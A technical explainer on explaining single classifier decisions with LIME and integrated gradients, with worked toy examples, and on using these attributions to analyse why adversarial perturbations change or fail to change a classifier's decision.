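# Explaining Individual Classifier Decisions with LIME and Integrated Gradients, and Using Them to Find Out Why Adversarial Attacks Succeed

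## Classifier scores, feature attributions and adversarial attacks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs by the object they show. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples, and training produces a function with a great many internal numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the classifier made a particular decision. Feature attribution is one way to explain a single decision. It assigns each feature of the input (a pixel, a patch of pixels, a word, a column of a table) a number for how much that feature contributed.

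Two attribution methods have been in wide use for about a decade. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which adds up the classifier's gradients between a neutral reference input and the real one. The main practical difference is that LIME only queries the model, so it works on any classifier that returns a score, while integrated gradients needs the model's gradients, so it works only on differentiable models.

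Both methods can also help an analyst after an adversarial attack. An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input so that a classifier misclassifies it, even though a person would still classify it correctly or, if the input is a malicious program, it still does what it did before.

### Logits, probabilities and gradients

A neural network classifier ends by computing one number for each class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier picks the first class.

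Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. An attack succeeds when the margin, which is the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the true class, becomes positive. If the first class is the true one and an attacker wants the second, the margin here is 1 − 3 = −2.

An attribution explains one score at a time, which may be a probability, a logit or a margin. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), the analyst picks one output of the network, usually the one for the correct class, and looks for each feature's contribution to it.

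The gradient of a score lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone moves by a tiny amount. For a neural network, standard software computes the whole list in a single backward pass, which takes little computing time even for an image with many thousands of pixels.

Gradients take little compute, but they only describe how the score changes close to an input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one feature, whose score rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so an explanation based on it wrongly gives the feature no credit, even though only the feature could have raised the score from 0 to 1.

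### What an attribution measures

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of contributions, one per feature, relative to a baseline input. For an image, the baseline might be a black picture. They argue that a baseline is hard to avoid because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. Their method, integrated gradients, satisfies completeness, meaning that the contributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.

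Each contribution has a sign, which shows whether the feature counts for or against the prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can then weigh those reasons against medical knowledge. However, the list describes the model, and a model can be right about a patient for poor reasons. Reading the numbers as causal effects also requires further argument. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that most attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions.

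A gradient and a contribution therefore measure different things, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will equal 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an investor deciding where to put the next dollar would choose the second investment. But if the investor has put 10,000 dollars into the first and 100 into the second, the first contributes 10,500 dollars of the final capital and the second contributes 1,000. Explaining where that capital came from requires these contributions rather than the gradient.

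In general, no single map of the input can both measure local sensitivity and give complete attributions. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this for piecewise-linear networks. In one of its examples, the score equals 3x1 + x2 throughout a region that contains the inputs (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4). The gradient is (3, 1) at each input, so a measure of local sensitivity must be the same for all three. Complete attributions cannot be the same, because they must add up to the score less the score at the baseline, and the three scores are 6, 8 and 16.

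Cooperative game theory, the study of how groups share what they earn together, has a well-known rule for dividing a total, called the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the features can be added. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME belongs to the same family of additive explanations, although its usual settings do not produce Shapley values.

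### A classifier small enough to check by hand

The need for such a rule is easiest to see in a toy classifier with three features:

f = x1·x2 + x3

In this invented example, the classifier flags an input when f is at least 4. The numbers are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. The input x = (2, 2, 1) has a score of 2·2 + 1 = 5, so the classifier flags it. An attacker who wants the input to pass has to lower the score by more than 1.

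The gradient of f is (x2, x1, 1), which at this input is (2, 2, 1). Lowering x1 by 0.1 should therefore lower the score by 0.2, from 5 to 4.8, which matches the true score of 1.9·2 + 1 = 4.8. The gradient estimate becomes inaccurate when x1 and x2 both change by more than a small amount. If both fall by 1, the estimate is 1, while the true score is 1·1 + 1 = 2.

With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), where the score is 0, the contributions should add up to the score of 5. An obvious way to compute them is to multiply each entry of this gradient by the value of its feature. Practitioners do the same with the coefficients of linear models, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the product a reasonable starting point. Here it gives (4, 4, 1), which adds up to 9 instead of 5.

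The surplus of 4 comes from the product x1·x2. Setting either x1 or x2 to zero would remove all 4 points, and gradient times input credits each feature with the full 4, so it counts the product twice. One could instead start from the baseline and add the features one by one, recording how much the score rises each time. If x1 is added before x2, the product stays at zero until x2 is added, so x2 gets all 4 points. In the opposite order, x1 gets them. The Shapley value averages over all orders, and each feature comes first in half of them, so each gets 2 points.

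| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Add x1 before x2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Add x2 before x1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The Shapley values match the gradient at this input, (2, 2, 1), only because of the numbers chosen. At (3, 2, 1), the score is 7, the gradient is (2, 3, 1) and the Shapley values are (3, 3, 1).

The error in gradient times input depends on how curved the model is. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider attribution methods that are complete, assign zero to features without influence, and add attributions when models are added. They prove that, for a smooth model, any such method equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear. In the toy classifier, gradient times input totals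 9 but complete attributions must total 5, so the remainder adds up to −4. Their result does not determine how to divide the remainder among the features, and they see no consensus in the field on what a "correct" explanation would be.

The last three rows of the table divide the same 5 points without arithmetical error. They differ because the formula does not determine how to split a product between its features. Attributions can also depend on the baseline. For the bare product x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients gives each feature one half when the baseline is (0, 0) and gives everything to x2 when the baseline is (1, 0). They regard both results as valid because each compares the input with a different baseline. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret if its rule and baseline are not reported.

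### Adversarial attacks and two kinds of failure

Attacks on classifiers predate modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early work to 1988 and notes that by 2004 researchers had found adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to construct such examples against neural networks. Later attacks used physical objects, such as printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that make a classifier misclassify road signs.

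NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker may only be able to send queries and read the replies. Similarly, a defender can run LIME with only query access, but needs the kind of access a white-box attacker has to use integrated gradients.

*T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defending models that process images and text together, cites recent studies which found that these newer models are also highly vulnerable to small perturbations, despite performing well on unfamiliar tasks. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacked inputs with the correct labels. NIST considers this one of the most promising defences but notes that it lowers accuracy.

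Most of this work concerns a model that reacts to changes it should ignore. The attacker slightly alters the original input x to produce the attacked input x_adv. A person sees no relevant difference between the two, but the classifier changes its decision. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring changes it should react to. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and models with this failure still classified it as a 3.

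Similar cases occur in models that process language. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied a network that answers questions about pictures. Asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were, the network correctly answered "very". The researchers used integrated gradients to find that it relied on only a few words of the question, such as "how" and "bricks". When they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the network still answered "very".

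Tramèr and colleagues found that stopping a classifier from reacting to irrelevant changes in an image can conflict with making it react to relevant ones. They examined a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change to the pixels within a set limit could alter its correct decision. The researchers then changed images within that limit so that people saw a different digit. Because of the guarantee, the classifier kept its original decision even where it should have changed. It agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images produced by an automated procedure and 12% of those the researchers made by hand.

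The distinction also affects what an attribution can detect. When a model overreacts, the score changes between x and x_adv, and an analyst can divide that change among the features that were altered. The score may not change if the model fails to react, so the analyst has to look instead for features that should matter but receive almost no credit. Deciding which features should matter requires a judgement from outside the model. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, point out that the same misclassified input can be an example of either failure, depending on which original input it is compared with.

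### Two meanings of "why"

"Why did the attack succeed?" can mean either "which of these changes moved this score?" or "what in the model made it vulnerable?" People often confuse the two questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

Feature attributions directly address which changes moved the score, a question that involves only one classifier and two inputs. A simple check is to restore a changed feature to its original value, run the classifier again and see how far the score recovers. The scores themselves are not in dispute, but when features act jointly, as in the toy classifier, how to divide credit among them is partly a matter of convention.

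Explaining why a model is vulnerable requires looking at how it behaves across many inputs and at the training that produced that behaviour. Researchers have proposed several explanations. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts an influential one from 2014, that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly in inputs with very many features. Suppose, for example, that a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score. Each pixel adds only 0.0005, but the total is 5. Tramèr and colleagues instead connect oversensitivity with patterns in the data that predict the right label but that small perturbations can destroy. Jacobsen and colleagues blame much of the failure to react on the usual training objective, which gives a network no incentive to use every feature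 that distinguishes the classes once a few of them predict the label well.

An attribution for one attacked image cannot show which of these accounts is correct. In the calculation above, a perfect attribution would consist of 10,000 equal contributions of 0.0005, whether the weights reflected real patterns in the data or an accident of training. Better evidence comes from comparing models and changing how they are trained. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with a different design or different training data, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one model. Jacobsen and colleagues changed the training objective they suspected of causing the failure. The revised objective reduced the failure, which is evidence that the original objective contributed to it.

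## Running LIME on one decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes copies of an input with different parts removed and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a simple model, called the surrogate, that predicts these scores from the parts that remain. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton et al., 2025) counts 21,343 papers that cited the original publication by January 2025, and sorts the later variants by which step of the algorithm each one changes.

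### Switching parts of the input off

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. These are the distinct words in a text, or the superpixels in an image, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME records which parts are present as a list, with a 1 for each part present and a 0 for each part missing. The list for the original input contains only ones. The classifier itself may use a different representation, such as lists of numbers that represent words.

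LIME then switches off random subsets of the parts. For text, it first picks how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many words at random (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). If it removes "good" from a review, it removes every occurrence of the word. Users can also have LIME treat each occurrence separately, but according to the LIME documentation, this option is only for classifiers that take word order into account.

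When LIME removes a patch from an image, it has to fill the space with something. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the released software keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, and by default fills a removed patch with its own average colour. A patch that is already almost uniform in colour hardly changes when it is removed, so it can receive a weight near zero even if the classifier depends on it.

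The classifier then scores every altered copy, usually with the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. The running time depends mainly on the classifier's speed and the number of copies, which is 5,000 for a text and 1,000 for an image by default. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, an image network from Google, took about ten minutes.

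### Fitting the surrogate

Some copies keep almost the whole input and others lose most of it. LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, using an exponential kernel:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and D(x, z) is the distance between them. A copy identical to the original has a weight of 1, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The choice of σ can change the explanation.

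For text and images, the software measures distance by the angle between the two lists of ones and zeros, so the weight depends only on the share of parts that are missing. With the default width, the formula in Mardaoui and Garreau gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy that lacks a tenth of its parts, 0.50 to one that lacks half, and 0.02 to one that lacks nine tenths. For images, "local" is a loose description, because with 100 patches and a coin flip for each, a copy usually lacks between 40 and 60 of them.

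The surrogate g is a linear model. It predicts a copy's score by adding an intercept and the weights of the parts that are present. LIME measures how badly the surrogate imitates the classifier with a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z'))²

The sum runs over all the copies. For each copy, f(z) is the classifier's score, z' is the list of ones and zeros, and g(z') is the surrogate's prediction from that list. An error on a nearby copy adds more to the sum than an equally large error on a distant one.

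A surrogate with hundreds of weights would be of little use to a reader, so the full objective also includes a penalty for complexity:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate that minimizes the expression in brackets. G is the set of allowed surrogates, here all linear models, and Ω(g) is the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to K parts by setting the penalty to zero if at most K parts have a nonzero weight and to infinity otherwise.

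Trying every selection of K parts to find the best one is rarely feasible, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words out of 100. LIME instead uses Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. LIME selects K parts by relaxing the penalty, which lets more parts receive nonzero weights. It then discards the Lasso weights and fits new ones for the selected parts by weighted least squares.

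The released software differs somewhat from the paper. It uses Lasso to select parts only if the user asks for it. By default, it adds parts one at a time when K is 6 or less. For larger K, it fits all the parts together and keeps the K parts with the largest weights. It then uses ridge regression for the final fit, which mildly penalizes large weights. Mardaoui and Garreau consider this penalty negligible with thousands of copies and a few dozen words.

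The last step is to read the weights, whose signs show whether each part counts for or against the class. The software also returns the intercept, the surrogate's prediction for the original input, and R², which measures how well the surrogate reproduces the variation in the scores (1 is a perfect fit). An analyst should check these numbers before interpreting the weights, because LIME returns weights even when the surrogate fits badly.

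Two runs on the same input can give different weights because the copies are random. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights for images approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. Mardaoui and Garreau show the same for text, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) derives explicit formulas for the limiting weights for tables. For inputs with many parts, these guarantees would require an impractical number of copies.

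### Tables of numbers

"Switching off" has a less obvious meaning for a number in a table, since a patient always has some age. By default, LIME divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The entry for a column is 1 if the altered row's value falls into the same bin as the original's, and 0 otherwise. For a column of categories, the entry is 1 if the category is the same. For tables, LIME therefore needs the training data, or at least summary statistics of it, which it does not need for text or images.

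*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two columns. The first has the bins "below 2", "2 to 7" and "above 7", and the second has the bins "below 0" and "0 or more". For the row (4, 2), the weight of the first column measures the effect of a value between 2 and 7 compared with a value outside that range. It is not a slope, and it does not show what would happen if the 4 became a 5.

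The classifier takes numbers as input, not bins, so LIME replaces each bin with a value drawn at random from within it. Sokol and colleagues identify this as an extra source of randomness, absent when LIME explains text or image classifiers.

Bins can also hide an attack. Suppose an attacker changes the first value from 4 to 6 and the classifier reverses its decision. Both values are in the same bin, so LIME gives both rows practically the same weights, apart from sampling noise. An analyst can switch off the binning, but Sokol and colleagues warn that this makes the explanation less local, because only the distance weighting and the sampling around the input then keep it local.

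### The toy classifier

The toy classifier from the previous section, f = x1·x2 + x3, has three features, so we can try all 8 ways of switching them on and off instead of sampling at random. The calculation below uses the input (2, 2, 1), sets a feature to 0 when it is off, gives all 8 combinations equal weight and keeps all three features in the explanation.

When the samples are weighted equally, a feature's weight in the surrogate is twice the difference between the average score when the feature is on and the overall average score. Garreau and Mardaoui derive this formula for a very wide kernel. The 8 scores add up to 12, so the overall average is 1.5. The average is 2.5 when x1 is on, 2.5 when x2 is on and 2 when x3 is on, so the weights are 2, 2 and 1. The surrogate's average prediction must also be 1.5, so its intercept is −1.

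| Features on | Classifier's score | Surrogate's prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| x1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| All three | 5 | 4 | 1 |

At the full input, the surrogate predicts −1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 4, while the classifier's score is 5. More samples would not close this gap, since the calculation already includes every combination. The gap comes from the product x1·x2. Switching x1 on adds 4 points if x2 is on and nothing if x2 is off, but a linear surrogate has a single weight for x1, and the best fit is the average, 2. The prediction is therefore 1 too low whenever x1 and x2 are both on or both off, and 1 too high whenever only one of them is on. The surrogate's R² is about 0.69.

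This matters to someone who wants to know which change would reverse the decision. Based on the weight of x1, removing it would lower the score from 5 to 3, but the true score without x1 is 1. The weight of x3 correctly predicts a fall from 5 to 4, which is still enough for the classifier to flag the input. But the surrogate's own prediction without x3 is 3, which is below the threshold. Making the change and rerunning the classifier is safer than relying on the surrogate for the new decision.

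Limiting an explanation to K parts can also mislead. With K = 2, LIME would keep x1 and x2 and drop x3, even though x3 adds a point to the score in every combination. A feature missing from an explanation may therefore still have influenced the decision.

The weights (2, 2, 1) equal the Shapley values here, but the two differ when three or more parts act jointly. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels in a given shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over p patches, LIME gives each patch a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). They confirmed this by running LIME on an image of a handwritten digit. With five patches, each weight is about 1/16, so the weights sum to about 5/16, although the detector's output is 1. The Shapley values would be 1/5 each. LIME's weights therefore do not always satisfy completeness, and they can make a pattern look unimportant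 because it extends over many patches.

Language has many such interactions. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one by one, such as LIME, credit both "never" and "fails" for the positive sentiment, even though it comes from their combination. Masking "never" alone turns the score negative. Their method adds terms for groups of words to the surrogate. In the toy classifier, one such term for the pair x1 and x2, with a weight of 4, would make the surrogate exact.

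Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random maskings of each input and found that their method reproduced language models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that don't model interactions. Their method handles inputs with about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods that search through all possible interactions handle about 20. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) had already questioned whether LIME and similar methods are reliable when features interact, and proposed a way to detect interactions in individual predictions.

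Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the original paper. They wrote that a classifier that is highly non-linear even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies. They also described a problem that a better surrogate would not solve. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching patches on and off cannot reveal this, because the tone belongs to the whole image. An analyst would have to give LIME a different feature to switch off, such as the colour tone.

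### Tests against known answers

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain Inception's three most probable labels for a photograph: electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, and LIME highlighted the fretboard as the reason Inception labelled it electric. They considered this reassuring because confusing the two guitars' fretboards is a reasonable mistake. However, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cautions that plausible results are not evidence that an explanation is sound, since the surrogate can be very different from the network.

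A better test uses classifiers whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most 10 features for each review. They then ran LIME with 15,000 copies per review, let it select 10 words, and measured what share of the important words it found. On average, LIME found more than 90% for both kinds of classifier on both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often has no effect.

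The result shows that LIME can find a few relevant words among many irrelevant ones, but the test was easy. LIME could select as many words as the classifier could use, so there was little risk of leaving out a relevant word for lack of space. Logistic regression is also close to the linear form that the surrogate assumes. The test checked only whether LIME found the right words, not whether their weights were the right size. An analyst needs accurate weights to know how much of a score one change explains.

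Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on more complex classifiers, including random forests and support vector machines. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, then used each explanation alone to predict whether removing those features would change the classifier's decision. LIME did better than the three alternatives they tried on every classifier. This test is closer to what an analyst of an attack needs, although it tests the effect of removing a group of features rather than each weight separately.

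Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, checked the size of the contributions given by LIME and four other methods. They generated 2,000 formulas whose terms add up to the output, so they knew each term's contribution exactly. If a term involved several features, they compared its contribution with the sum of the contributions a method gave those features, so the method did not have to divide the credit correctly among them. The errors of all five methods still grew with the number of features and with the number and complexity of the interactions.

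They also trained models with known contributions on real data and measured the error as a cosine distance, which is 0 when the estimated contributions are in the right proportions. LIME's error ranged from 0.06 for a neural network on criminal justice data to 0.95 for a simpler model on credit data. The error of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, never exceeded 0.05. Some of LIME's error may come from how they converted its weights to contributions. They multiplied each weight by the feature's value, which treats the weight as a slope, but LIME's default weights for tables compare bins. Even so, the results give little reason to expect success on models with 10 features to carry over to neural networks, which usually contain more interactions than the models in this test.

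### A classifier that relied on message headers

LIME's best-known success with text was exposing a flaw in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell posts in an online discussion group about atheism from posts in one about Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But when they used LIME to explain one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

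The classifier relied on "Posting" because the word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The word comes from message headers. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, the presence of headers such as "NNTP-Posting-Host" distinguishes almost every group in this collection. Removing the headers did not fully solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

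Held-out accuracy could not reveal this weakness, since the held-out posts had the same headers. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject as a separate test. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was only 57.3%, barely better than guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words was less accurate than the first classifier on the original posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). The drop to 57.3% is independent evidence that the explanation identified a real problem.

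One explanation may not be typical, and users can't read thousands, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, which chooses a few decisions to inspect. It runs LIME on many inputs and scores each feature's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the explanations. It first selects the explanation whose features have the highest total importance, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most importance from features not yet covered, until it reaches the number the user is willing to read. The selected explanations are guaranteed to cover at least 63% of the feature importance that the best set of that size would cover. In a simulation, the researchers trained pairs of random forests that were equally accurate on validation data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on test data, because some features were misleading. Simulated users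 who rejected predictions based on those features identified the better forest more often with submodular pick than with randomly chosen explanations, especially when they saw only a few. The method suits text better than images, because the same word can appear in many documents but a patch belongs to only one image.

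## Running integrated gradients on one decision

The network from the first section computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient of f is 1 up to x = 1 and 0 beyond it, so it is zero at x = 2 even though the score has risen from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients avoids this failure by averaging the gradient over all the values between the baseline and the input. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the feature a contribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the score.

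### The formula

With several features, the method averages each feature's gradient along a straight line:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

Here b is the baseline, x is the input and i is the feature. The number α marks a position on the line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). At α = 0.3, every feature has moved 30% of the way from its baseline value to its actual value. If the baseline is a black image, the line consists of copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to full. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the factor in front of it is how far the feature moves.

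For text, an analyst computes the gradient with respect to the numbers that represent each word, since a word itself cannot change by a tiny amount. The analyst then adds up the contributions of each word's numbers to get the word's total contribution.

In the toy classifier, f = x1·x2 + x3, the line from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 1) consists of the points (2α, 2α, α) for α from 0 to 1. On this line, the gradient (x2, x1, 1) equals (2α, 2α, 1). Since α averages 0.5, the average gradient is (1, 1, 1). Multiplying it by the distances 2, 2 and 1 gives contributions of (2, 2, 1), which add up to the score of 5.

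### Why the contributions add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the total change in a function equals the integral of its rate of change. Let h(α) be the score at position α on the line, so that h(0) is the score at the baseline and h(1) is the score at the input. Then:

f(x) − f(b) = h(1) − h(0) = ∫₀¹ h′(α) dα

By the chain rule, the rate of change of the score is the sum of the features' separate effects:

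h′(α) = Σ (x_i − b_i) · ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i

Integrating each term of this sum separately gives the contribution of one feature, so the contributions add up to f(x) − f(b). In the toy classifier, the score along the line is h(α) = 4α² + α, and its rate of change is 8α + 1. The features x1 and x2 each supply 4α of this rate, and x3 supplies 1. Integrating these terms gives contributions of 2, 2 and 1.

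Neural networks complicate the proof because functions such as ReLU have kinks, where the gradient does not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that it was enough for the score to be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that it is not. Cantor's staircase, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

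They prove completeness under two stronger conditions. The steepness of the score must have an upper limit, which rules out the staircase, and the gradient must exist at almost every point of the line itself. The second condition can fail even for a simple score such as max(x1, x2), which has a kink wherever x1 = x2 and therefore no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software still returns numbers at such points because it follows a fixed convention for ties.

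Completeness lets an analyst add up the contributions of a group of features and read the total as a share of the score. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

### Choosing the number of steps

For most networks, nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software replaces it with an average over m points on the line:

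IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f(b + (k/m)(x − b))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

Each point requires one gradient computation. The completeness gap, which is the difference between the sum of the computed contributions and f(x) − f(b), shows how far the approximation is off in total. For the toy classifier, the formula gives these results:

| Steps (m) | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
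| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 1 | 5.04 | 0.04 |
| Exact integral | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

With a single step, the method uses only the gradient at the input, so with a baseline of zero it reduces to gradient times input. With m steps, the gap here is 4/m, so doubling the number of steps halves it.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They advise developers to check the gap and add steps if it is too large. For a translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because its score was highly non-linear. Large language models can also need many steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, the gap changed little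 beyond about 500 steps. A Qwen model converged more slowly, and the researchers used 1,000.

Placing the points better can greatly reduce the number of steps needed. The sum above takes the gradient at the end of each interval, which overestimates the average when the gradient is rising. For the toy classifier, taking it at the middle gives the exact answer in one step, since the gradient at α = 0.5 is (1, 1, 1). Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation page for a software library that implements the method, lists five rules for placing the points and describes Gauss-Legendre quadrature as the fastest to converge. This rule sets both the positions of the points and their weights. Captum uses it with 50 points by default and can return the completeness gap along with the contributions.

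Gauss-Legendre quadrature with m points is exact whenever the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or less. To meet this condition, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, replaced ReLU with a quadratic function, which makes the logit a polynomial in the input. For a network with three such blocks, four points give the exact integral. Ordinary ReLU networks have no such guarantee, because their gradients jump where a ReLU switches on or off.

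A small gap does not prove that each contribution is accurate, since errors can cancel when the contributions are added. For the score x1² − x2² at the input (2, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0), the exact contributions are 4 and −4. Approximating them with one step gives 8 and −8, which are twice as large, but the gap is still zero because both pairs add up to 0. An analyst can check for this by repeating the computation with more steps and seeing whether the individual contributions change.

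*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) made this kind of comparison for a related method, which divides the score among routes through the network. It used 1,012 images of the digit 3, with the results at 512 steps as the reference. The gap was below 1% of the difference in score even at the smallest setting, 8 steps. By 64 steps, the highest-ranked routes overlapped with those at 512 steps by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

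### What each axiom rules out

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms, properties they thought any good attribution should have, because they doubted that experiments could tell a bad attribution from a badly behaved model. For example, if the score drops after someone scrambles the highest-rated pixels, the attribution may have found the important pixels, or the score may have dropped because the scrambled image is unlike those the network was trained on.

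**Sensitivity** has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must receive a nonzero contribution. This rules out plain gradients, as the ReLU example shows, and guided backpropagation, an older method that passes the score back only through the ReLUs that are active at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME does not guarantee sensitivity either, because its altered copies may all fall on a flat part of the function. Second, any feature that the score does not depend on must receive a contribution of zero.

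**Implementation invariance** requires equal attributions for two networks that return the same score for every input, even if their internal calculations differ. Training can produce different internal numbers for the same function, and an explanation of that function should not depend on them. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement because it uses only the function's gradients. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not satisfy it. They pass the score back layer by layer, replacing gradients with ratios of finite differences. These ratios do not obey the chain rule, so the result depends on how the network divides its calculation into layers.

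**Linearity** means that if a score is a weighted sum of two others, its attribution must be the same weighted sum of theirs. A method that rescales every attribution so that the largest contribution is 1 breaks this rule, because doubling the score leaves the attribution unchanged. Linearity is convenient for studying attacks because an analyst can get the attribution of the margin by subtracting the true logit's attribution from the wrong logit's, as long as both use the same baseline.

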